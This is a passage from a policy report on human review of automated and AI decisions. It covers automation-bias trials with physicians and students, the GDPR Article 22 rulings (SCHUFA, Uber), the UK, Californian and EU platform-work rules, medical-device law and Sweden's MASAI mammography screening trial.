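Even a good course helps reviewers only if it makes them better at rejecting wrong outputs. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, far more than most employers will provide. The training included critical evaluation of AI output. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

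Physicians who received the unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The faulty advice also reduced the share of cases in which physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right, from 90.5% to 76.1%.

These averages may understate the harm. ChatGPT's advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if both groups did equally well on the rest, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians in the second group presumably never read the wrong advice.

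The trial shows that 20 hours of training didn't make physicians immune to bad AI advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because all the physicians had taken it, and untrained physicians might have done much worse. No group worked without AI, so part of the gap between the groups may reflect how much good advice helped the first group.

Studies that do compare different amounts of training have mostly used students or members of the public. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned some high school seniors to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and its proper use. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Across both groups, they adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. Reading the text didn't significantly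 reduce that share, and the students who read it ignored more of the correct recommendations. If training affected reviewers the same way, it would take up employers' time and lead to fewer good decisions without catching more errors.

A longer and more practical course did better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils at a French middle school who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who hadn't. In the workshop, pupils judged a chatbot's answers and revised their questions. Two days later, both groups worked on science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested questions to ask it, some of which left out important information. After using one of these poor questions, pupils from the workshop followed up 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately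 and got modestly higher final scores.

School timetables decided which classes attended, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and two days is a short time to measure effects. A secondary finding was that pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes didn't reliably predict how they behaved with the chatbot or how well they did. If the same is true of employees, employers will learn little about who can catch an error from a self-rating questionnaire after a course.

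Training can also change how people use a chatbot without improving their decisions. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 adults to rank items for survival scenarios, first alone and then with GPT-4o. Everyone watched a short video on AI literacy. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts, and the other learned to counter the chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. In the second group, the chatbot was less likely to put an item in the same wrong position as the user had. But its advice still reflected users' mistakes about as often as before, and the group's final rankings were no more accurate than the other group's.

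Telling people to be suspicious of AI may worsen their performance. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, of the German research centre TRR 318, had participants classify images with the help of an AI whose advice got worse during the experiment. Urging participants to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to harm it.

More specific advice, such as "check the sources", can also mislead reviewers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. They resisted the model's wrong advice only 35% of the time when it came with a citation that supported it, compared with 92% without such support. The citations may not have caused the difference, because physicians already convinced by the answer may have read the source more generously. Still, a reviewer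 who checks a source that seems to support a wrong answer has followed the training and may approve the error with more confidence.

*What is Human in Judgment?* gives a more hopeful comparison, although it didn't test a course.

In this 2026 comparison, the rate of automation bias was 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and 9.0% among the general public. But the cadets were about as reluctant as the public to follow correct advice. Their lower rate of automation bias could come from their training, how the academy selects them or experience with similar tasks.

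On-screen warnings may help reviewers even after they have taken a course on AI's limits. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, which the researchers calculated from the ratings of three different language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings depend on those three models detecting the error, so if all three made the same mistake, the physician would presumably see a green light.

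## Automated decisions under data protection and platform work law

The European Union restricted automated decisions years before it passed the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The recitals give the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

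Article 22 covers formulas too simple to count as AI, as well as systems outside the AI Act's high-risk categories. Its weakness is that it stops applying once a person takes a real part in the decision, so much of the law described below deals with what counts as a real part.

### The rule and its exceptions

An organisation may fully automate a significant decision about a person only if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself contain safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

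Organisations may therefore need reviewers both before a decision, when human involvement keeps it outside Article 22, and afterwards, when the person affected asks for a review.

Article 22 is worded as a right, but the EU's Court of Justice reads it as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone objects. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also describes it as a general ban with listed exceptions.

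The contract exception covers only automated decisions that are "necessary". The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that preceded the EDPB, read that word narrowly in guidelines from 2018. Under the guidelines, an automated decision isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work just as well. In the group's example, an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job may be able to show that it can't draw up a shortlist without first rejecting unsuitable applications automatically.

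On this reading, a shortage of reviewers can become a legal reason to make decisions without them. An employer with ten applicants would struggle to justify automatic rejection. An employer with 50,000 applicants and three recruiters has a fair case, and would then have to provide human review only to rejected applicants who asked for it.

### Authority and competence to change the decision

Article 22 doesn't describe the human who intervenes, but the Working Party's guidelines require a reviewer who has the "authority and competence to change the decision" and considers all the relevant data. Token involvement isn't enough, so a decision still counts as solely automated if an employee routinely applies a machine's profiles to people without actually influencing the result.

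This definition describes what a reviewer must be able to do, but the guidelines name no qualification, length of training or maximum caseload. They require both competence and authority, and a reviewer may have only one. A junior loan officer may understand an application well but have no power to depart from the score, while a branch manager with that power may not have assessed a loan for ten years.

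The test needs these conditions because even a clerk who approves 500 files a day without reading them is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. If "solely automated" meant only that no human was a necessary cause of the decision, that clerk's approval would satisfy the law. Baum and Laux add that people also need the capacity, information and authority to make their position effective, and the guidelines include similar conditions in the legal test.

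### When a score is already the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice decided the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), which concerned a different way around Article 22. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA for an explanation and asked it to erase data the applicant considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

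The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications almost every time. The judges were also concerned that applicants might get no explanation if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would have no duty to give one, and the lender wouldn't know how the score had been calculated.

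As a result, a company that produces scores can fall under Article 22 even if a human at another company makes the final decision. Unless that human gives real weight to something other than the score, producing the score already counts as making the decision. The ruling doesn't say what rate of agreement with the score would count as drawing on it "strongly", and a high rate would be as hard to interpret as it was with VioGén's risk scores.

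Baum and Laux distinguish people who form a judgement independently of a system from people who form it through the system, and argue that the value of a human check often depends on this difference. A loan officer who studies an applicant's income and debts before looking at the score provides an independent check, while one who starts from the score and skims the file for reasons to agree provides a much weaker one, although both sign the same form. The independent check takes longer, so a lender that wants to show it doesn't draw strongly on scores will probably need more staff, or staff with fewer files.

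The ruling may also create work for people at the credit agency. If the agency relies on the contract exception or on consent, it must offer applicants human intervention. An employee of the agency could correct a wrong entry or recalculate a score, but couldn't grant the loan.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether human reviewers had made any difference to Uber's decisions to remove several drivers from its app. Uber's software had flagged signs of fraud, and the company said that members of a specialist team in Kraków had looked into the cases before it ended the drivers' access. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021 and found that the dismissals were not solely automated.

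The appeal court disagreed. It found that the human involvement was little more than a symbolic act and noted that the drivers had had no chance to be heard. Uber therefore had to give them information about how it had reached the decisions. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court applied Article 22 to automated profiles and scores, including one that estimated the probability that a driver was committing fraud.

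The two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same team because they demanded different evidence. The lower court accepted a description of the procedure, while the appeal court wanted to know whether the procedure could have changed the outcome. A reviewer who never hears the driver's side has little basis for challenging a fraud alert. For example, the trip data would not show whether a passenger had a good reason for cancelling a trip that looked suspicious.

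These rulings came about because drivers, supported by a campaign group, spent years in court. Most people who lose an account or a loan won't do that, so an organisation with a weak review process may never have to show a judge what its reviewers did.

### Why a token reviewer is attractive

Article 22 gives organisations a reason to involve a human, but not necessarily one who reviews well. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year, and each reviewer has 1,000 hours a year to check them. The table compares three ways to organise the work, again with invented figures.

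| Arrangement | Review time | Hours per year | Reviewers needed | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine decides, and 2% of applicants ask for a human review | 30 minutes per request | 1,000 | 1 | Yes |
| A person examines every application | 12 minutes each | 20,000 | 20 | No |
| A person clicks "approve" on every result | 20 seconds each | 556 | Fewer than 1 | Yes, but the lender can claim otherwise |

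The token arrangement is the cheapest and, if nobody challenges it, also brings the fewest duties. The lender doesn't have to find an exception that permits automation or offer human intervention afterwards. It can also argue that it doesn't have to explain the system's logic to applicants, because the GDPR expressly requires this only for decisions covered by Article 22. An applicant who might have exposed the 20-second check may therefore never learn enough to suspect that the review was inadequate.

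A rule that applied to all significant decisions, with or without a human, would remove this incentive. Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so regulators and courts have to judge the quality of the human involvement to know whether the article applies. They usually have to do so from outside the organisation, after the decision.

### The UK and California define human involvement

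The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions, which took effect in February 2026, define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The government may also make regulations declaring that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful, so a minister could in theory decide a question that took the Amsterdam courts years to resolve.

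The Act doesn't mention competence. That expectation still comes from the ICO's guidance on AI, which predates the Act. The ICO expects reviewers to weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, the organisation may have to treat the decisions as solely automated. This usefully puts the burden of proof on the organisation. It could also encourage reviewers to add a sentence of justification to each file, which would be weak evidence of genuine assessment if the sentence were always the same.

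The UK reform also lets organisations make most significant decisions without human involvement, as long as they tell people about the decisions, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. The invented lender could therefore lawfully use the arrangement in the first row of the table without arguing that it is necessary. One reviewer who spends half an hour on a disputed refusal may well do more good than one who clicks through 100,000 files. But the lender still has a reason to prefer the token arrangement, because it also avoids the safeguards.

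California's privacy agency wrote the conditions for human involvement directly into its regulations on automated decision-making technology. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part of the rules, which covers significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The rules apply when technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must:

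- know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision,
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision, and
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The list is clearer than anything in the GDPR, and an examiner could test reviewers on it by giving them a score and a file and asking what the score means, which facts might contradict it and what they would do next. As in the AI Act, however, nothing expressly requires reviewers to know the subject, such as lending or medicine.

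California's rules have the same weakness as Article 22, because they do not apply to a business that meets the three conditions. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, for instance as a key factor in it, but the agency dropped that wording in 2025. As a result, the Californian rules may not cover a lender whose staff analyse each file but rely heavily on a purchased score, whereas under the SCHUFA ruling the credit agency that supplied the score could be making an automated decision.

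### Staffing and job protection under the Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive protects ride-hailing drivers, food couriers and other platform workers, whether employed or self-employed, from automated management. Unlike Article 22, its main oversight duty covers decisions that automated systems only support as well as those they take, so a platform can't avoid the duty by adding a token human reviewer.

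Article 10 of the directive requires platforms to have "sufficient human resources" to oversee automated decisions and evaluate their effects. The people who do this must have the competence, training and authority the work requires, including to override decisions. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing it.

Neither Article 22 nor the AI Act contains that last protection, which addresses a weakness of internal review. A reviewer at a delivery company who restores the accounts of 200 couriers in a month may cost the company money and embarrass the team that built the software. Without protection, the reviewer might restore only ten. Managers at some Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited overrides. The directive would at least give platform reviewers in a similar position a legal argument, though it can't easily protect them from being quietly passed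 over for promotion.

Like the AI Act, the directive doesn't define competence. It doesn't define "sufficient" either, but the other duties in Article 10 give some idea of the workload. Platforms must evaluate the effects of individual automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. If they find a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, they must act, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it. A human must also make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account.

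Baum and Laux's categories show why these duties call for different staff. Someone who must approve each suspension can block it before it takes effect, and needs time for every case. Someone who evaluates the system every two years can only influence later decisions, and needs access to the combined data and the skill to analyse it. A platform could have plenty of data analysts and still leave one person to decide on hundreds of suspensions a day.

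The paragraph on suspensions requires a decision by "a human being" but doesn't repeat the requirement for competence, training and authority that applies to the people charged with oversight and evaluation. A platform might therefore argue that any employee can make the decision. Article 11 reduces this risk somewhat, because workers can discuss a decision with a contact person who must have the necessary competence, training and authority. They can also ask the platform to review the decision, and it must give a reasoned reply within two weeks. That deadline puts pressure on staffing that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't, because an overloaded platform will miss it and workers will notice the delay.

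| | What the reviewer must know | What the reviewer must do | Authority | Number of reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Act with ICO guidance | Enough to go against the recommendation | Weigh the recommendation against all the available data | To go against it | None set, though the ICO's audit toolkit calls for manageable caseloads |
| California's regulations | How to interpret and use the output | Analyse the output and other relevant information | To make or change the decision | None set |
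| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Undefined "competence" and training | Oversee decisions and evaluate their effects | To override decisions | "Sufficient" |

Data protection authorities will help enforce these provisions, and the directive allows them to impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum. Member states must first write the provisions into national law, however, because a directive doesn't by itself create duties for private companies. A courier in a country that misses the 2 December 2026 deadline can't sue a platform for breaching Article 10 and has to rely on the GDPR and any protection national law already offers.

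### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has already amended the AI Act. It replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies. Under the proposal, an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could take it.

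European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society groups, objected to both changes. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* argues that they would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Automated decisions could then become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and human intervention might become a formality.

The change in structure probably matters less than EDRi fears. Forbidding something except in three situations is logically the same as allowing it only in those three, although courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly. The change to the contract exception is more substantial, because an organisation would no longer need a shortage of reviewers to justify fully automated decisions. Under the Working Party's guidelines, the employer with 50,000 applicants could automate its first selection because its recruiters couldn't review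 every application. Under the Commission's text, the employer with ten applicants could also argue that automation was necessary, even if it had three recruiters free to do the work.

The Commission's approach has some merit. If lenders could automate openly, they would have less reason to pretend that a clerk had decided, and they could spend reviewers' time on applicants with a complaint. This would help only if those applicants knew they could ask for a human and a reviewer with enough time was available.

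Member states were unconvinced at first. On 20 February, the Council's presidency, which leads negotiations among governments, circulated its first compromise, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*, this text deleted the amendment, leaving Article 22 unchanged. A second compromise included a redraft, but *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a lobbying letter sent to German officials in April, called it practically the same as the current law and a missed opportunity to make the rules on automated decisions fit for the future.

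The presidency's third version, dated 21 May, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and kept the three exceptions and the right to human intervention. But it kept part of the Commission's idea in a recital, which says that an organisation isn't barred from automating a decision just because a human could take it. Where several automated methods would be equally effective, the organisation should use the least intrusive. Courts can use a recital to interpret "necessary", so the government side had only partly retreated at that stage. None of this wording specifies what competence reviewers need.

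On 21 October the member states agreed their negotiating mandate, document ST 14756/26, which the Council of the EU announced the same day in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Public debate about the mandate has largely concerned matters other than automated decisions. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* lists changes on personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but doesn't mention automated decisions. *AI*, a statement by the Austrian privacy group noyb, attacks the mandate mainly for giving AI companies wide freedom to use personal data. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

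Parliament has yet to agree its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027, and can't begin negotiations with the Council until it does. In June, a joint draft report from two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from the civil liberties committee's earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since proposed many alternatives, and noyb's *Ranking* analyses more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the related rules on electronic privacy. The original Article 22 remains in force until Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

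Another part of the package could affect how easily people discover token reviewers. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) notes, in connection with a European Trade Union Institute study, that Uber drivers have used their GDPR right to see their data to defend their rights at work. According to the study, the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights. EDRi points out that the proposal would let companies refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection. A driver who wants evidence for a dismissal claim has such a purpose.

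The Council's May draft was more favourable to the driver, because a company would have to demonstrate abusive intent. However, one example of abuse in its recitals is a request intended "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". A platform facing a lawsuit could try to use that phrase against a driver who asks who reviewed the case and what information the reviewer saw.

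## Medical devices and imaging: the qualified clinician as safeguard

Hospitals seldom have to create a new job to review AI output, because a licensed clinician already reads the scan and signs the report. Laws on medical devices are written on the assumption that this clinician exists. They regulate the product in detail but largely leave professional licensing bodies and hospital managers to decide who uses it and how much time that person has. The arrangement suits devices that fail visibly, such as a pump that stops, but software can miss a tumour without any sign of failure, and the patient then depends on the clinician to find it.

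### The user in European device law

The safety requirements in Annex I of the EU's 2017 Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) require manufacturers to consider the knowledge, experience, education and training of a device's expected users, in order to reduce errors in use. Manufacturers must address risks first through safe design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and only then through warnings and, where appropriate, training. Their instructions must state any special training or qualifications that users need.

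In practice, the manufacturer decides who is competent. The maker of software that marks possible lung nodules could restrict it to radiologists or offer it to any doctor who treats chest patients. The second choice brings a larger market, but the manufacturer must then show that less specialised doctors can use the software safely. For most diagnostic software, an independent certification organisation called a notified body examines that evidence before the product can be sold.

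Device law offers less protection once the hospital has installed the product. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*, a briefing from March 2026, points out that the MDR focuses on manufacturers and puts no comparable obligations on the institutions that use AI. The notified body's certification covers the nodule software but not how a hospital staffs its use. If a hospital buys the software for its radiologists and then lets a junior doctor rely on it at night, that would contradict the instructions and might count against the hospital in a negligence case.

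### Whether the AI Act should apply as well

Article 26 of the AI Act would fill this gap by requiring the hospital, as deployer, to assign competent overseers. It applies to medical AI only if the software counts as high-risk, which means that the AI is itself a device or a safety component of one, and that device law requires a notified body to assess it. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this definition covers the vast majority of AI-enabled devices, except for a narrow group that manufacturers may certify themselves.

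Lawmakers could still change this by moving the MDR from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists the product laws the Act works alongside. Products under Section A laws must meet the Act's high-risk duties as well as the product law, while almost none of the Act applies directly to products under Section B laws.

| | Section A (current law) | Section B (Commission's proposal) |
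|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer designs for human oversight (Article 14) | From 2 August 2028, unless the Commission limits the duty | Only if the Commission writes a similar duty into device law |
| Hospital assigns competent overseers (Article 26) | From 2 August 2028 | No |
| Manufacturer considers users' training (MDR) | Yes | Yes |

In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed the move to Section B in COM(2025) 1023, a wider revision of device law. Parliament then tried to make the move sooner, through the Digital Omnibus on AI. It voted for the move by a large majority on 26 March 2026, according to Medical Device Network. Governments wanted both sets of requirements to apply in parallel, and they won. MedTech Europe, the industry's association, acknowledged this on 7 May, the day of the political agreement, and said the revision of device law was now the critical means of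 addressing its concerns.

The agreement could still reduce manufacturers' duties. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union instructed the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where device law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act. In those cases the Commission can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, provided that overall protection doesn't fall. It could therefore relax Article 14's rules on designing for oversight, but it couldn't use this power to release hospitals from their duty under Article 26 to find competent overseers.

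Even for Article 14, equivalence would be hard to show. The MDR's rules on use errors don't mention automation bias or the ability to override an output. Official guidance on how the two laws interact acknowledges that device law doesn't explicitly address risks specific to AI, according to *Simplification or Back to Square One*, a commentary from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center.

The industry's main argument for Section B is that it would avoid duplication. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, written for MedTech Europe, Olbrechts (2026) gives the example of a company whose software helps pathologists detect cancer. Device law already requires the company to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety after sale, and he argues that a separate assessment of the AI would repeat this work without adding a meaningful check for patients. He also wants the same specialists to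 assess both the AI and the device, because the risk to a patient comes from the two together. He says device law would keep the safeguards, including human oversight.

Opponents doubt the last point. The proposal would let the Commission add AI requirements to device law later, but the Petrie-Flom Center found no draft of them. Until they exist, clinicians would depend on ordinary instructions for use, which typically describe a product's purpose and performance but contain little about automation bias or how accuracy can decline as clinical practice changes. Health Action International adds that the AI Act already allows manufacturers to include its requirements in the existing device assessment, so they can avoid much of the duplication.

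The two sides partly agree. Olbrechts also worries about a period in which neither regime clearly applies, and asks for specific requirements with firm dates. He accepts that not all notified bodies have the expertise to assess AI, a shortage that affects the industry's plan as much as the current law. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* predicts that significant parts of the AI Act would reappear in device law. An expert quoted by Medical Device Network welcomes the integration, but expects a "disorderly transition" before it brings any benefit.

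Machinery is a useful precedent because the Digital Omnibus on AI did move it to Section B. In exchange, the Commission must write the Act's requirements on system design, including human oversight, into machinery law in time for August 2028, but it doesn't have to carry over Article 26. If devices followed the same route, manufacturers would still have to build software that people can oversee, but the AI Act would no longer require hospitals to provide those people.

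So the duplication argument is strong for manufacturers' duties but weak for Article 26, which repeats nothing in the MDR. A lawmaker who accepted the industry's argument could move the design rules and leave the hospital's duty in place. How much patients would lose without Article 26 depends on the setting. A radiology department already employs licensed specialists, so the vague requirement of "necessary competence" adds little there. The requirement would matter more in a general practice where a nurse uses AI to judge skin lesions, since no specialist register guarantees that the nurse can tell when the software is wrong.

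The Council of the European Union's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), recorded that several governments supported limiting how the AI Act applies to devices, although some wanted changes to the Commission's powers to set AI requirements. Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December for a version of the regulation that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from independent checks, which is a reason to treat its view with some caution.

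Member states adopted their common position on 8 December. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* criticises that text too for lowering the safety requirements for AI. Parliament was aiming for a full vote in early 2027, after which it can negotiate with the member states. Devices stay in Section A in the meantime. If the revision takes effect before August 2028, hospitals may never have to comply with Article 26 for medical AI.

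### The reader in US device rules

About three quarters of the AI-enabled devices listed by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are for radiology. The agency clears most of them as aids to a clinician. Its regulation for software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and some other images states that the device is "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist". Another regulation, for software that alerts clinicians to urgent scans, specifies that the software doesn't remove any case from the reading queue, so radiologists may see the scans in a better order but still have to read them all.

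Manufacturers of the marking software must test whether it improves readers' performance, and must describe in the labelling the intended user and the necessary training. The evidence for the product therefore depends partly on the readers' skill. If a company tested its software with breast specialists, the results are weak evidence of how much it would help a general radiologist who reads a few mammograms a day. However, the FDA generally doesn't regulate medical practice, so the states that license doctors and the hospitals that employ them decide who reads the scans.

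Having a qualified radiologist read the images doesn't guarantee that a tool helps. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) examined an older generation of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, using the records of 323,973 women. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. By then, American clinics had used such software for more than a decade. Current AI is far better, but it is allowed under much the same legal arrangement as the older tools, a cleared product plus a qualified reader.

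Device law doesn't always require human review. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a clinician's interpretation. Its maker had to show that the software was accurate on its own. Companies that keep a radiologist in the process avoid that burden, which may be one reason so many products include human review as a safeguard.

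### Decision support outside the device rules

Some medical software is exempt from US device regulation because a clinician can check it. The exemption, which Congress created in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, covers software that gives recommendations to healthcare professionals, as long as those professionals can "independently review the basis" for the recommendations and the developer doesn't intend them to rely primarily on the software.

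A program that suggests an antibiotic could qualify for the exemption if it displays the patient's test results and the guideline it followed, because a doctor can compare the advice with its sources. The exemption excludes software that processes medical images, such as a program that analyses X-rays. This exclusion is sensible because a neural network's reasons for marking a grey patch are much harder to inspect than a published guideline.

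The FDA's guidance of January 2026 loosened the conditions for some products. In the 2022 version, the agency generally expected software to offer a list of options, because a single recommendation could steer the clinician too strongly. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Developers no longer have to pad a list with implausible alternatives, but a doctor who sees only one recommendation has less reason to consider others.

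The exemption is weak because it depends on whether the software makes review possible, not on whether review happens. Software can display every source to a doctor who has four minutes for the patient and no time to open any of them. The FDA recognised in 2022 that urgent decisions increase automation bias because users can't adequately consider other information. A crowded outpatient clinic can have the same effect without an emergency. The law also requires that a healthcare professional be able to review the basis for the advice, but not that the professional be a specialist. Family doctors decide for themselves whether they can judge advice about a rare cancer.

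### A reader defined by numbers

US mammography law leaves much less to judgement. Congress passed the Mammography Quality Standards Act in 1992, and the rules under it set minimum amounts of study and practice, on top of the medical licence and the specialist certificate or training:

| Requirement for reading mammograms | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Education before qualifying | 60 hours, including 15 in the previous three years |
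| Supervised reading before qualifying | 240 examinations, normally within six months |
| Continuing practice | 960 examinations in 24 months |
| Continuing education | 15 hours in 36 months |
| Training for a new type of mammography | 8 hours |

A physician who falls below 960 examinations must stop reading alone until they have read 240 under supervision, or enough to bring the total back to 960 if that is fewer. Inspectors visit facilities every year and can check all of this from records, which is far easier than judging "necessary competence" under the AI Act.

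A requirement of 960 examinations in two years is still modest, at about two per working day. If screening finds cancer in five women per thousand, a physician who reads only the minimum will find about five cancers in that time. Under guidance for Britain's NHS breast screening programme, readers should read 5,000 cases a year, roughly ten times that minimum. They also take PERFORMS, a test made up of difficult cases with known answers.

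American facilities must also track each physician's results, including the share of women recalled for further tests and the cancers found. This comes close to measuring the physician's skill, but there is no pass mark, and five cancers in two years are too few to distinguish skill from luck.

### Scarce radiologists and the MASAI trial

The UK's Royal College of Radiologists found in its 2024 census that the country had 29% fewer consultant clinical radiologists than it needed, and expected the shortfall to reach 39% by 2029. The NHS spent £325 million in 2024 on outsourcing, overtime and temporary staff to get scans read. The college represents radiologists and has an interest in a high estimate of need, but hospitals wouldn't spend that much if they had enough staff to read scans.

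The best evidence that AI can help the same number of radiologists screen more women comes from Sweden's MASAI trial. European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, and the trial tested whether AI could identify the women for whom one reading is enough. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the areas the software had marked.

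| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists carried out 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found after a clear result and before the next screening, and are the clearest sign of what readers missed. In the final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, the rate was 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, which was its aim. It didn't establish that AI reduces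 interval cancers, because the difference could be due to chance.

The benefit of the additional detections is also less certain than their number suggests. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings. Some of the other 65 would presumably have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have caused harm. Follow-up longer than two years can better show how many cancers were of each kind.

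The trial's 44% cut in readings is very encouraging for staffing, but it wouldn't carry over everywhere. It came from removing second readings, and American clinics normally use only one reader. Breast screening is also only part of a radiologist's work, so the cut would help much less at a hospital with a backlog of CT scans. The trial also measured readings rather than hours. A radiologist who is the only one to look at a mammogram may take longer over it, and every recalled woman needs further examinations.

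In MASAI, a radiologist still read every mammogram. Dropping the human reading for the lowest-scoring mammograms would save far more labour, but the trial didn't test this.

### When fewer readings meet a minimum volume

A minimum number of readings ensures that readers practise, but it also limits how many readers a given caseload can keep qualified. Suppose a screening service examines 30,000 women a year and has two people read each mammogram. That makes 60,000 readings, enough for 12 readers at the British minimum of 5,000 (ignoring other cases that count towards it). If AI cuts readings by 44%, 33,600 remain, enough for six. If the service kept all 12, they would average 2,800 each, well below the minimum.

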